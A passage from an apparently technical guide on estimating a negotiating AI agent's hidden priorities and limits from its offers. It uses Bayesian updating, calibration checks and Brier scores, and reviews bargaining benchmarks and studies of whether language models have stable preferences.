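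*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) studies about 265,000 used-car negotiations that each followed an auction, and uses the auction bids as additional evidence. *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data* (Qian and Yu, 2026) estimates traders' attitudes to risk along with their valuations, because a cautious seller may accept a price that a bolder seller with the same walk-away price would refuse.

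The eBay sellers in the second test had about 11 recorded negotiations each. Cui and Yu left out sellers with only a few because they considered estimation nearly impossible with so few. The café owner sees one negotiation at a time, but a marketplace that hosts the seller's agent, or a purchasing group whose members share their records, could collect enough to use such a method.

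## Stating the uncertainty and testing it

The estimate for the oven seller ends in six probabilities, one per ranking, and these are awkward to use in the middle of a negotiation. A more useful summary gives an interval for each weight, the probability of any ranking on which a decision depends, and a range for what each package under discussion is worth to the agent. For the oven it looks like this:

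| Quantity | Seller gives up 0.1 per offer | Seller gives up 0.1 or 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of price, 80% interval | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Weight of delivery, 80% interval | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Weight of warranty, 80% interval | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Probability that warranty outweighs delivery | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Value of the $4,600 counter-offer to the seller, mean | 0.66 | 0.61 |
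| The same, 80% interval | 0.53 to 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.73 |

Each interval is the shortest that holds at least 80% of the probability. With only six candidates, the intervals are coarse and most hold more than 80%. The interval for the counter-offer holds 99% in the first column and 85% in the second, so it helps to write the actual figure next to each interval. An interval from 0.17 to 0.50 covers every weight the ranking formula allows, so the offers haven't narrowed the range for that weight at all.

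The fourth row helps the buyer with a particular choice. Suppose she would accept either delivery in one week with no warranty or delivery in five weeks with the full 60-month warranty, at the same price. The seller prefers the first package exactly when warranty has a larger weight than delivery. The buyer needs only the probability of that, not the whole ranking, to judge which package the seller is likely to prefer.

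She should calculate a package's value using each complete candidate set of weights, not the ends of the separate intervals. Combining the lowest weights in the first column gives the counter-offer a value of 0.40, and combining the highest gives 0.87. No candidate produces either value, because its weights must add up to 1.

For a walk-away price, the summary is an interval in dollars. If the grinder seller's limit is at least $400, it lies between $500 and $700 with a probability of 91%. Without that condition, half of the probability falls below $400, so the condition belongs in the same sentence as the interval.

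The same goes for the candidate list and the likelihood. The two columns above use the same offers and differ only in how fast the buyer assumes the seller concedes. If the buyer reports a 22% chance that warranty outweighs delivery, they should add that this assumes the seller gives up about 0.1 per offer and that one of these six sets of weights is roughly right. If two assumptions seem about equally plausible, the buyer should report both results.

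### Why the top candidate isn't enough

The most probable ranking for the oven is PDW (price first, then delivery, then warranty), but its probability is only 0.38, so it is more likely to be wrong than right. Negotiating as if it were true also hides the firmer conclusion that warranty comes last, which has a probability of 0.71 because DPW puts warranty last too.

The top candidate can depend on how the observer groups the possibilities. When the buyer considered both speeds, the most probable combination of ranking and speed was PDW with the slower speed, at 0.167. Adding the probabilities of the two speeds for each ranking made DWP the most probable ranking, at 0.185, but neither lead is large enough to act on.

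Cui and Lin trained a small language model to estimate probabilities for the six possible orders of priority in their camping game, and found that it was overconfident. On average, it gave the order it rated most likely a probability of 72.5%, but that order was correct only 51.8% of the time. Anyone who relied on that order alone would have been wrong in almost half of the cases, rather than the quarter or so implied by the model's probabilities.

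### Predicting the next offer

The simplest test is to write down a prediction of the agent's next offer before it arrives. The order matters because an observer who has already seen the offer can usually find a pace or a noise level that explains it.

For the grinder, each combination of limit and pace predicts a fourth price, such as $784 for a limit of $700 with λ = 0.3. Weighting these predictions by their posterior probabilities and adding the $15 of noise gives a mean of $760 and an 80% interval from $735 to $787. If the agent then repeats its price of $820, something is wrong with the model, which assigns a probability of less than 1 in 500 to a price that high. The agent may have stopped conceding or may never have followed the model's concession rule.

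A successful prediction is much weaker evidence, because quite different limits predict nearly the same next offer. The interval for the limit is $200 wide, while the interval for the next price is $52 wide. The buyer should also compare her prediction with a naive one. Repeating the last cut of $80 gives $740, which is also inside her interval.

One negotiation provides few such tests. Three offers out of three will fall inside her 80% intervals about half the time if the intervals are accurate (0.8³ = 0.51), and one time in eight if they really contain only 50% of offers. Three hits therefore favour accurate intervals by only about 4 to 1, so we need records from many negotiations to find out whether the method is overconfident.

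### Testing on agents with known utilities

Predicting an agent's next offers tests only the part of the model that is visible in offers. To test the estimates of the weights or the limit, the observer needs agents whose true values she knows, which are easiest to get by simulation. She draws a utility function and a pace at random, generates offers from them, runs her method on the offers alone, and records whether the 80% interval contains the true value. She repeats this a few hundred times. With 200 runs, sound 80% intervals should contain the true value in roughly 74% to 86% of runs. With 20 runs, the range is about 62% to 98%, too wide to be of much use.

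If the analyst simulates agents by drawing their utility functions from her prior and their offers from her likelihood, her intervals must contain the true values at their stated rate, apart from chance variation. A larger discrepancy means there is an error in the calculation. Testing the method on agents that violate her assumptions is more informative.

Suppose a buyer estimates a seller's limit from its first price cut alone. She assumes that the seller closes 20% of the gap to its limit each round, with a standard deviation of $15. Dividing the cut by 0.2 also multiplies the noise by five, to $75, so her 80% interval is the estimate plus or minus $96. The seller opens at $1,000 and its limit is $500. In a case this simple, the normal curve gives the results directly:

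| Share of the gap the seller really closes | Average estimate of the limit | 80% intervals that hold $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $500 | 80% |
| 22% | $450 | 70% |
| 25% | $375 | 35% |
| 30% | $250 | 2% |

A modest error about the pace is enough to make the intervals nearly useless, although they look just as precise. The buyer can treat the pace as unknown, or widen the intervals until they contain the true value often enough across all the paces she considers plausible.

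Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, used both kinds of check on a Bayesian model of how people learn what others value. They simulated 945 pairs of programs to see whether their method recovered the values they had put in. In each pair, one program made choices for 25 rounds while the other tried to learn its preferences. They also compared a faster, sampled version of the update with one that used the full list of candidates, and the two posteriors correlated at more than 0.993 in every case. An observer who replaces a ranking list with sampled weights could make the same comparison on a small negotiation.

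Simulated agents are more regular than language models, so a harder test is to give a language model an invented table of points and let it bargain, as Cosentino and colleagues did with their car contracts. The observer still knows the true utility function but no longer controls how the agent turns it into offers.

### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the truth, grades a whole set of probabilities in one number. The truth counts as 1 for the correct candidate and 0 for the others. Suppose the oven seller's true ranking turns out to be PDW. The score is

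(0.621² + 0.335² + 0.203² + 0.067² + 0.012² + 0.004²) / 6 = 0.091

where 0.621 is 1 − 0.379. That beats the 0.139 for equal probabilities. If the true ranking were PWD, which the buyer gave a probability of 0.203, her score would be 0.149, slightly worse than if she had learned nothing.

Treating the top candidate as certain also worsens the buyer's expected score. Giving PDW a probability of 1 scores 0 if PDW is correct and 0.333 if it isn't. If her posterior is sound, she can expect an average of 0.116 by reporting it unchanged and 0.207 by putting all the probability on PDW. The second figure is worse than the 0.139 she would get by ignoring the offers and giving every candidate equal probability.

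A single score depends heavily on luck, so only averages over many negotiations are informative. Researchers scale the score differently. Cui and Lin divide by the number of candidates, as above. Others divide by 2, which would turn the 0.139 into 0.417, or don't divide at all, which would make it 0.833.

A method can pick the right top candidate more often without getting a better Brier score. Cui and Lin trained one model directly on the correct orders of priority, and its top candidate was right 45.3% of the time. The same kind of model without that training was right 12.6% of the time, which is below chance. Both had a Brier score of 0.163, because the trained model was so overconfident when wrong that this cancelled out its greater accuracy. A set of simple keyword rules had a better score, 0.134, although its top candidate was right only 19.1% of the time.

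### How well opponent models have done

Researchers usually judge an opponent model in one of two ways. They can compare its estimated utilities with the true ones, as Konishi and colleagues did using squared errors and Chang and Fujita did using correlations. They can also give the model to a negotiating program and see whether the deals improve. Neither approach tests whether the model's stated probabilities are right.

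Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues took the second approach in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, running 17,920 matches. They removed the opponent models from programs built for the 2010 to 2012 competitions and put each one into the same four negotiators, which differed only in how fast they conceded. At each turn, the negotiator listed packages that were about equally good for itself and used the model to pick the one the opponent would like best. Each negotiator faced eight opponents in seven scenarios, which ranged from 27 to 188,160 possible packages. The researchers recorded the negotiator's average utility, how long it took to reach a deal, and how far the deal was from the efficient frontier and from the fair outcome under two standard definitions.

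They ran the matches once with a three-minute limit and once with a limit on rounds, where a slow model costs nothing. The average utilities were:

| Opponent model | Three-minute limit | Limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the opponent | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| Best counting model | 0.7260 | 0.7199 |
| Bayesian, with an assumed concession curve | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
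| Bayesian, with constant concessions | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

The bottom row shows the factored method of Hindriks and Tykhonov. With a time limit, it did worse than no model, partly because it was so slow that its negotiators completed about a third fewer rounds. Without time pressure, it helped a little. With the three-minute limit, the best counting model captured about 84% of the benefit of perfect knowledge.

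But even perfect knowledge added only 0.016 to average utility, though it added 0.041 in the largest scenario, where good packages are harder to find by chance. These negotiators used the model only to choose between packages they already liked equally, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a buyer could gain by using an estimate of the walk-away price to hold out for more.

The Bayesian models did worst where their assumptions failed. One opponent offered its packages in order from best to worst, so its preferences should have been easy to infer. Against it, the constant-concession model left its user 0.054 worse off than having no model, while the three better counting models gained about 0.006. Against an opponent that bid at random, the same counting models gained 0.029 to 0.039 and both Bayesian models lost slightly. Like Tunalı and colleagues, Baarslag and colleagues attribute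 counting's success partly to its weaker assumptions. They left out the full-list Bayesian method, which couldn't handle more than about 1,000 packages, and every Bayesian model they tested assumed a fixed pattern of concession. The results are therefore strong evidence against assuming a pace of concession, but weaker evidence against Bayesian updating in general.

It's less clear whether estimates get better as a negotiation goes on. Baarslag and colleagues didn't track accuracy over time, though they expected the Bayesian estimates to get steadily worse against a random bidder. In the camping game, the small model trained by Cui and Lin had its worst score, 0.146, at the start, and it did better than assigning equal probabilities at 14 of the 17 turns with enough data. When they updated on one remark at a time, the probabilities got worse as evidence accumulated. More offers help only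 if the likelihood is roughly right; otherwise they make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

### TERMS-Bench

The most detailed test of language models as observers is TERMS-Bench, a price-bargaining benchmark from Zhang and colleagues. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations of up to ten rounds, as buyer in some and seller in others. The opponent was a program with three hidden properties: its limit, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stance, which was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A language model put the program's moves into words but did not influence them. Because the researchers wrote the program, they knew the true values of these properties in every negotiation and could calculate the exact posterior.

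The program came in six versions. Some responded mainly to their own hidden properties and others mainly to the model's recent offers. The wording of the messages reflected the program's stance in only some versions. The last two versions added heavy noise or constant pressure. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides.

The *belief error* in the models' round-by-round estimates is the average of three parts: the error in the limit as a share of the price range, the error in urgency, and a Brier score for stance, halved to run from 0 to 1. It ranged from 0.212 for Grok 4.20 to 0.271 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.222 and GPT-5.5 at 0.228. Stance contributed the most to the error. Giving the three stances equal probability scores 0.333 on that part. None of the leading models reduced its error over the ten rounds.

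More accurate beliefs didn't reliably lead to better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but captured only 60% of the available gains, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model, had a lower belief error than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.251) but captured only 19% of the gains, compared with 64% for Gemini. All 13 models also earned less when the program's messages carried real information about its stance than when they carried none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models giving too much away to a friendly partner and reacting badly to pressure.

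To find out why, they gave some models extra information. In one version, the model received a summary of the exact posterior every round, with the mean and a 90% interval for the limit, the probabilities of the stances, and a measure of the overall uncertainty. They preferred a summary to the full list of probabilities because the full list depends on how finely one divides up the possible values. In another version, the model learned the true hidden properties. The yardstick was a reference policy, calculated to earn the most on average against this particular program. The next table shows how much of the gap between each model's normal results and the reference policy each step closed:

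| Model | Exact posterior | True properties as well | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

(A negative remainder means that the model, once it knew everything, did better than the reference policy. That is possible because the policy relies on a simplified grid of prices and properties.)

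The 1% gain could mean that Claude Opus 4.7's own beliefs were already about as good as the exact ones, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it could also mean the model couldn't turn the posterior into better offers. Some evidence favours the second explanation. The reference policy doesn't know the true properties either, yet it earns much more using the same posterior and full knowledge of how the program behaves. Claude Opus 4.7 also did very well when it was given a definite answer instead of a range.

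Cui and Lin found a similar disconnect in their small model. When they replaced its stated beliefs with the correct order of priorities just before it chose an action, the action changed in only 1.5% of turns. A wrong order changed the action in 1.8% of turns. If a user asks a language model to estimate the other side's priorities and then lets the same model make the offers, the estimate may not affect the offers.

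In TERMS-Bench, language models estimate the hidden properties of a simulated partner, which is the reverse of a person estimating those of a language model. The partner also follows one fixed rule and bargains only over price, so inferring several weights from a less regular agent is probably harder. The results date from May 2026, and the newest models tested are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The model ranking seems fairly stable across settings. When the researchers repeated the test for eleven of the models with real products and prices from Amazon, the order by share of gains barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.90).

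### People without a spreadsheet

People often infer what others want from their choices, and they seem to do so in a roughly Bayesian way. In the first of two experiments by Stanley and colleagues, 83 students watched four computer characters choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another player. One character maximised the total payoff, one cared only about itself, one wanted to come out ahead of the other player, and one preferred to lose. After each choice, the students predicted what the same character would do next, but they never learned whether they were right. In the second, 73 students predicted each other's choices and saw the results.

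A single choice usually revealed little about a character's preferences. For example, three of the four characters would choose an option that gave them four more points and the other player two more. The students' predictions changed gradually as they saw more choices. A model that updates probabilities over continuous preferences matched those predictions better than models that sort people into a few types and models that don't use Bayes' rule.

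This shows how people update but not that they reach the right answer, because a Bayesian model with a poor prior can describe someone's mistakes just as well. The task was also far easier than a negotiation. The characters had fixed preferences and nothing to gain by hiding them, they chose between two visible options, and each student made 160 predictions. The oven buyer has only three offers from an agent that may be bluffing, and she can't see which other packages it considered. Without calculating, she may well update in the right direction, but she is unlikely to notice how much her conclusion depends on the pace of concession she assumes.

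## When the agent's offers do not follow one stable utility function

Every estimate so far assumes that the agent bases all its offers on one set of weights. This assumption can fail in four ways. The agent may have stable preferences but choose erratically. Its preferences or instructions may change during the negotiation. Something other than value may influence its offers, such as the first number anyone mentioned or the other side's wishes. Or its choices may contradict each other so much that no utility function fits them.

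Each failure has a visible sign, but something more ordinary can produce the same sign:

| What is happening | Visible sign | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The posterior stays flat | Offers that fit every candidate equally well |
| A change midway | The posterior swings between candidates | A wrong assumption about the pace of concession |
| An influence other than value | Prediction errors all lean one way | A wrong pace, again |
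| No utility function fits | A cycle of preferences | Chance, when the agent is nearly indifferent |

### Erratic offers and changed instructions

An agent with stable preferences may still vary its offers. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and an agent may also make mistakes or vary its offers on purpose, as ChargingBoul does. Assuming that the agent always acts the same way in the same situation makes estimation easier, but Albrecht and Stone point out that this assumption rules out both mistakes and deliberate randomness.

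A flat posterior is a reliable sign of randomness only if the observer's σ is wide enough. Suppose an offer hits the target under one candidate and misses it by 0.15 under another. At σ = 0.2, the offer favours the first candidate by 1.3 to 1. At σ = 0.05, the ratio is 90 to 1, even if the agent picked the package at random. With a narrow σ, the posterior for a random agent therefore settles on whichever candidate happened to fit the earlier offers best, and only failed predictions of the next offers will reveal the problem.

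Suppose the agent's priorities change midway through the oven negotiation. After three offers, the buyer estimated a 0.71 probability that warranty was the agent's least important issue. The supplier's repair team then becomes overbooked, and a manager tells the agent to avoid long warranties. The agent's fourth offer is $4,300, three weeks and no warranty, and its fifth is $4,100 on the same terms. If the buyer keeps using σ = 0.1 and an assumed loss of 0.1 per offer, the probability that warranty is least important falls to 0.39 after the fourth offer and 0.19 after the fifth. The most probable ranking changes with each offer, from PDW to PWD to DWP.

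A seller with stable preferences could also have made the same five offers. If its weights were always 1/2 for warranty, 1/3 for price and 1/6 for delivery, the offers were worth 1.00, 0.75, 0.58, 0.68 and 0.62 to it. The seller would have conceded quickly and then taken back part of the concession, which is unusual but possible. From the offers alone, the buyer can't tell whether the agent's priorities changed or she misjudged how fast it concedes.

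Instructions can also change how an agent bargains while its utility function stays the same. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, once an offer had been made, the prompts told the agents to push for better terms in turns 6 to 15 and to converge on a deal from turn 16. From turn 31, the agents had to accept anything above their walk-away value or make one final counter-offer. The utility weights stayed fixed, but an observer who assumed a constant pace could easily mistake the shift at turn 16 for a change in priorities.

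### A cycle of three packages

Suppose the oven agent has no overall score for a package. When it compares two packages, it picks the one that is better for the supplier on more issues. The supplier still wants a high price, late delivery and a short warranty.

| Package | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | 3 weeks | 60 months |
| B | $4,500 | 1 week | none |
| C | $4,000 | 5 weeks | 30 months |

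The agent picks A over B because A has the higher price and the later delivery. It picks B over C because of B's price and warranty, but C over A because of C's delivery and warranty. No utility function can satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), so adding terms for pairs of issues doesn't help.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic "money pump" argument that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited. If an agent prefers package A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay $10 for each swap to a package it prefers, it can start with A, swap to C, then to B, then back to A, and end up with the same package and $30 less.

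A single cycle proves little. An agent that flips a coin for each of the three comparisons produces one 25% of the time. An agent with a stable utility function can produce one nearly as often if the packages are close in value. If they are worth 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 and the agent follows the choice model with β = 10, it produces a cycle 21% of the time. The observer therefore has to repeat each comparison, presenting the packages in both orders. Suppose that over many trials A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. If the agent had a single ranking with ordinary noise, A would beat C at least as often, so noise can't explain the cycle if C usually beats A.

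Ordinary offers almost never allow this test. The observer can't see which other offers the agent could have made, and the agent may have picked this one because the other side seemed likely to accept it. Circumstances also change between offers. A seller that refuses $4,800 and later proposes $4,700 on the same terms has apparently chosen less money over more, but its target may have fallen in the meantime. An observer who can freely adjust the assumed target, chances of acceptance and hidden limits can reconcile almost any series of offers with some utility function.

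For a strict test, the buyer would have to repeatedly ask the agent to choose between two packages, promising each time to sign whichever it picks. The agent would then have no reason to consider whether she will accept. Few buyers will want to make such promises to answer a theoretical question.

### Offers that follow the first number

The best evidence that language models can bargain on something other than value is the influence of the first price named in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations. Two copies of Qwen3-235B bargained over the ten terms 100 times in each of four conditions, which differed in who received a summary of the other side's priorities. In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, pooled across conditions, the agreed price was strongly related to the first price but only weakly related to either side's weight on price.

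This result concerns agreed prices, so it is only indirect evidence about individual offers. An agreed price depends on both sides, and each side could have been making sensible offers given where the other had started. The prompts also described the agents' own priorities as "critical", "important" or "flexible" instead of giving the numerical weights. Two sellers with quite different weights on price could therefore have received the same description, which would weaken the link between weights and prices even if each agent followed its prompt perfectly. The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 but reported the price comparison only for Qwen.

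In the same study, individual offers also varied with what the agent believed the other side wanted. Qwen sellers tended to lean towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers leaned away from what they believed the seller wanted. With DeepSeek-R1, both sides leaned towards each other's wishes. A buyer facing a seller that leans towards her wishes will underestimate its weights on the issues she has complained about. A seller facing a Qwen buyer may make the opposite mistake and think the buyer cares about an issue when it is only withholding something the seller wants.

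Making the agents plan their trades did not fix this. In a further experiment, before every offer, each agent had to write down one thing to concede and one to demand in return. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the deals came no closer to the efficient frontier, and the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. In one example, the buyer accepted a different down payment in exchange for a higher trade-in value, and the seller then demanded the trade-in value back in its next plan.

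Influences like these push prediction errors in one direction. Suppose a buyer predicts the agent's delivery times from the weights she has estimated, and the actual offers are consistently about a week closer to what she asked for. If she had only misjudged how fast the agent concedes, she would expect errors on every issue where its offers are changing. If the errors occur only on the issues she has mentioned, accommodation is the better explanation, and she can switch to the strategic model, which allows for offers that match her requests. She needs several offers to be reasonably sure, because four errors in a row fall in the same direction by chance one time in eight, and six do so one time in 32.

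### Whether language models have stable preferences

An agent can only reveal preferences that it has. The most prominent evidence that language models have them comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). *Utility Engineering* asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and then fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome. The larger the model, the better the fitted utilities predicted its other choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In answers to open questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

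Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option would look indifferent rather than inconsistent. To test how much inconsistency this pooling can hide, Wasson and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of short stories. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order of the options changed the model's ranking or whether it had one. After averaging over all sets and orders, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok that ranking matched none of the individual ones. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent.

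An agent's apparent preferences also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) retested this result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. GPT-4o answered "no preference" for every pair of countries when it could, but ranked the countries when that option was removed. Negotiation usually lacks that option too. An agent that has to propose a warranty length will propose one even if nothing in its instructions depends on the length, and an observer may mistake that habit for a preference.

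A choice that flips with the order of the options may not reflect any preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats a model that chooses this way as only responding to surface form. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a pattern that looks more like weak preferences. When one investment was better in every respect, the order determined none of the 1,260 choices. It mattered only when the models had to trade risk against return. If the agent in the oven example behaves the same way, the buyer can trust it to prefer $4,800 to $4,700, but the wording of her message might tip a close choice between a shorter warranty and a later delivery. Unfortunately, close choices give the most precise information about the weights.

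The task a model is doing when it makes a choice can affect that choice more than the wording does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If the espresso agent's rates were that unstable, three weeks of delivery time could be worth $167 in one setting and $412 or $68 in another. Weights estimated from an email negotiation may therefore not hold in a chat window.

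*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) offers an explanation for the cycles: a model's choices may come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Their choices were more inconsistent than any single ranking with independent noise could produce, even with the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. The number needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about five for the dilemmas. Each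 comparison was a fresh prompt, so it isn't clear whether a model would keep to one ranking during a single negotiation, where it can see its own earlier offers.

Other recent results suggest that models' preferences are stable. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), one fitted ranking per topic predicted 94% of held-out choices, on average across seven models. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that nine open-weight models' preferences about flights, restaurants and products remained stable when the wording and order changed, although preferences differed between models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then work on the one they chose. More capable models produced fewer cycles. When the researchers excluded models with a strong bias towards one position,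 this trend remained for choices between questions to answer but mostly disappeared for choices between work tasks.

Most AI negotiators are assigned a utility function, so it also matters how faithfully a model adopts it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical diagnoses in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They first inferred how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision. The inferred weights matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. When they then told the models which weights to use, the inferred weights usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning effort and 25% at minimal effort.

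On balance, capable models seem to have preferences stable enough to estimate when the options differ clearly, but the rates at which they trade one thing for another depend considerably on the setting. Models released since these studies may be more consistent, because consistency has tended to increase with capability. None of the coherence studies covered bargaining offers, where the agent also has reasons to hide its preferences.

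### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a wider σ, which makes every offer count for less but slows the buyer's learning if the agent is consistent. Weakened updates, which keep part of the previous probabilities each time, have a similar effect but leave more probability on candidates that look unlikely. If the agent's priorities change, the buyer can also drop old offers or reduce their influence each round.

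The next table applies these remedies to the five oven offers. The manager intervened after the third offer. The weakened updates use a formula from the GLEE competition, described below.

| Method | Warranty least important, after 3 offers | The same, after 5 offers | Warranty most important, after 5 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates, σ = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Wider σ of 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
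| Weakened updates | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Influence of old offers halves each round | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Only the last two offers | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

In this story warranty has become the most important issue, so forgetting does best. Ordinary updates do worst because the first three offers had nearly eliminated the rankings that are now correct. With the wider σ, the buyer ends up close to the 0.33 she started with, which doesn't overstate what she knows but also doesn't show that something changed.

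Giving old offers less weight wastes evidence if the agent's utility function hasn't changed. If an offer's weight halves each round, all the offers together count for less than two offers at full weight (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), however long the negotiation lasts. A buyer with only five offers usually has too little evidence to discount any of it, unless she has a specific reason to suspect a change, such as a new explanation from the agent or a sudden retreat on an issue it had conceded.

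For an agent that is only sometimes erratic, the observer can assume that a share α of its choices are random. Chawla and colleagues use this formula for a choice between two options:

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

The utilities here include the consistency parameter β. With α = 0.2, even a choice that would otherwise be almost impossible under a given candidate has a probability of at least 0.1, so no single choice can shift the odds between two candidates by more than 9 to 1. For an offer from N available packages, the first term becomes α/N.

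The observer can also add a "random" type, which always picks at random. Suppose that in every choice between two packages, two ordinary candidates rank the packages in opposite order, and an agent of either type follows its ranking 90% of the time. The prior probabilities are 0.45 for each candidate and 0.10 for the random type. If three of six choices fit each candidate, the probability of the random type rises to 0.70. If five of the six fit one candidate, it falls to 0.06. A high probability for the random type gives the buyer a clearer warning than a flat posterior, which can also mean that the offers didn't distinguish the candidates.

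The random type also has a drawback, because it gains probability whenever the listed candidates fit badly, including when the agent follows a stable utility function that isn't on the list. The supplier whose rushed machines need more repairs could look random to a buyer whose candidates are all weighted sums. She should try the extra terms for pairs of issues before she concludes that the agent has no preferences.

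### One offer in the GLEE competition

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) shows how much damage one misleading offer can do. GLEE is a competition in which programs play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against people and other AI systems. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay can cost them part of it. A player's *discount factor* measures patience. At 0.9, a payoff loses 10% of its value for each round of delay.

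Arnold's agent started with ten equally likely discount factors for its opponent, ranging from 0.5 to 0.99 and averaging 0.819. For each factor, it predicted the share that the opponent should demand and scored the actual demand with a normal curve, much as the concession model scores an offer. In one live game, a single demand raised the average to 0.92.

The agent then used this estimate to decide how much to ask for. In the standard theory of such games, with no deadline, the player making the proposal can claim a share of

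(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the opponent's. For a player with a factor of 0.9, raising the estimate of the opponent's factor from 0.819 to 0.92 lowers that share from 69% to 47%. Arnold reports that the jump turned a fair opening into a large concession. The opponents that set it off were erratic or reversed direction, so their demands said little about any fixed level of patience.

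Arnold's solution was to blend each new set of probabilities with the previous one:

new probabilities = (1 − m) × Bayesian result + m × previous probabilities, with m = 3/(3 + n)

Here n is the number of updates so far, including the current one. The first update keeps 75% of the old probabilities, the third keeps 50%, and the tenth keeps 23%. With this rule, the same demand would have raised the average from 0.819 to only 0.844, and the player in the example would still have claimed 65%. In one test against a simulated rational opponent whose discount factor was not among the ten, the average error after three demands fell from 0.053 to 0.023.

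An observer using weakened updates is slow to recognise an opponent that is really holding firm. Arnold therefore updates twice on a demand if the last three demands have fallen by no more than 0.5% of the sum. The resulting probabilities are also no longer true posteriors, and they depend on the order of the offers, so an observer who wants credible intervals should use simulated agents to check how often the intervals contain the true value.

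Better estimates did not clearly lead to better results. Arnold replaced all three of the agent's estimators with fixed assumptions and repeated the same simulated games, running 400 against each of 11 opponent types in each game family. The average bargaining score fell from 0.238 to 0.234 and the negotiation score from −0.251 to −0.262, but both changes were within the noise. In the persuasion games, the agent did better without its estimator (0.312 against 0.269), which Arnold attributes to a cautious design meant for dishonest sellers. In bargaining, the estimators improved the score by 0.001 against an opponent that made random demands and by 0.009 against a "deceptive" one that raised its demands again in 35% of rounds.

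Arnold created these opponents, and nobody measured how much the estimators contributed in live games, where the agent finished 55th of 198 teams. The agent also had other safeguards, such as accepting a profitable offer that had stopped changing, so the estimators may have added little.

### Declining to estimate

Sometimes the buyer should stop estimating the agent's weights, for example when a random type holds most of the probability, or when a series of predictions does no better than assuming the agent will repeat its last offer. She can then judge each package by its value to herself, propose the ones she likes and accept any that is good enough.

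She loses trades in which the agent would give up something that matters little to it and a lot to her. The loss may be small, since even perfect knowledge of the opponent added little in the tournaments run by Baarslag and colleagues. It could be much larger in a negotiation where the two sides have very different priorities and few packages suit both.

Even an erratic seller almost certainly prefers more money to less, so the buyer can still rely on that. She can also accept a binding offer that suits her. If the offer is $4,700 for the oven with delivery in two weeks, she can sign without knowing whether the agent gives more weight to the delivery or the warranty.

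## When different utility functions explain the same offers

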